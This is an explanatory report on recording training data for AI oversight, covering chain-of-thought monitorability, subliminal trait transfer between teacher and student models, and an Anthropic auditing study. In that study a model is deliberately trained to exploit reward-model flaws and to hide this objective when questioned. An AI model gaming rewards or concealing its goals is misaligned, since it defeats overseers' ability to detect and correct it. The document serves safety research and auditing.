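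Filters can also give a model feedback without a reward. Anthropic filtered some of the transcripts it used for imitation, and the filters could read the reasoning in them. If a filter removes transcripts with worrying reasoning, the model learns only from the rest, much as if a grader had given the removed ones a low score.

There is some direct evidence that imitation matters. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. This control is an imperfect guide to monitorability. Redwood thinks inherited reasoning could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

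### Subliminal learning

A person can at least inspect copied reasoning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed answers that weren't properly formatted lists of numbers and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. They compared these results with those of students trained on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been given the instruction.

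*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that, in the original experiments, the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. It also describes a possible mechanism, found by other researchers, in which the teacher's instruction acts roughly like adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, and the student learns a similar addition while imitating the teacher's output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes a later exception, in which a trait passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

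Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in a Qwen model, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In a test of preferences for politicians, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of answers, while the comparison student named him in 0.06%. But the effect was inconsistent even within Qwen, where students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

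Inspecting the numbers would not have exposed the teacher's preference. A simple classifier trained to separate the teacher's sequences from the comparison sequences scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more powerful classifier might do better, but the result shows why a developer needs to record which model wrote the data and what instructions it had.

The effect may not occur in ordinary large-scale training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* sets how complex this addition can be. In one test, the Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers at rank 32, but only 10% at rank 512, close to the 9% rate before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.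 It also depended on context, since removing the standing instructions that the student had seen during training reduced the rate at rank 32 from 50% to 13%.

The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues doesn't answer this objection, because it also used LoRA, at rank 8. Nief and colleagues could not test the original's strongest results, which came from OpenAI models fine-tuned by a method that OpenAI has not published. Subliminal learning is well established under some conditions, but there is little evidence that it happens when developers train all of a large model's weights. Ordinary imitation of another model's reasoning does not depend on subliminal learning.

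### An audit with access to training data

If an unwanted influence reaches a model, investigators may be able to find it in the training data. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a model to have a secret objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing the objective.

The model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew users would not want it. To create it, the researchers first trained the model on invented articles and papers describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests it had learned a general objective instead of 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide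 the objective when questioned.

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it. The successful teams did so by locating the small set of training documents about reward-model flaws. Some used tools that show which concepts are active inside the model, while others got useful clues from its responses. The fastest team used the internal tools, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the data by meaning would also have worked.

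This small comparison shows that investigators with training data can find a deliberately planted objective, but not that they need the data to do so. Even if access to the data made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team without it. That team also lacked the model's weights, so the result can't separate the value of the data from the value of looking inside the model. The teams also differed in size and experience.

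The training data also stated the flaws explicitly, which made them easier to find than they might be in practice. If a grader had lowered rewards after reading the model's reasoning, no document would describe the penalty. An error affecting fewer than 0.01% of rollouts might not appear in a sample. Finding either would require records of the feedback as well as the training text.

### What a usable record contains

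Developers need to save this information during training because they can't reliably reconstruct all of it later. A usable record would contain at least the following for each training example.

| Item | Why developers need it |
|---|---|
| The model version that wrote each token, and its instructions | Later models can inherit habits from earlier ones, and the subliminal-learning data did not reveal its teacher's preference. Lie detectors also depend on whether the model wrote the text. |
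| The probability of each token when the model wrote it | Importance weights need this number, and asynchronous systems often replace the old weights before anyone can recalculate the missing old logits. |
| The version of every grader and filter, its score and that score's share of the reward | Reward models go out of date, filters can act as graders, and OpenAI linked GPT-4o's sycophancy to a new combination of rewards. |
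| The exact input that each grader and filter received | Graders saw the reasoning of several Claude and OpenAI models without their developers noticing. |

For example, the record for one answer might show that version 212 of the model wrote the first 4,000 tokens and version 213 wrote the rest. It might also show that 80% of the reward came from version 7 of a reward model, which received only the prompt and final answer, and 20% from a second grader, which also received the reasoning. If the second grader wasn't supposed to receive the reasoning, a program could flag the error immediately. If the developer found the error only later, it could use the records to list every affected answer and every later model that trained on text from the affected versions.

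Storing the probabilities would take little space for a large training run. At two bytes per token, a 10,000-token answer needs 20 kilobytes, and 80 million such answers need 1.6 terabytes. To measure how much an exposed grader had changed the model, the developer would also need a saved copy of the model from before the first exposure, so that it could repeat the training with the reasoning hidden.
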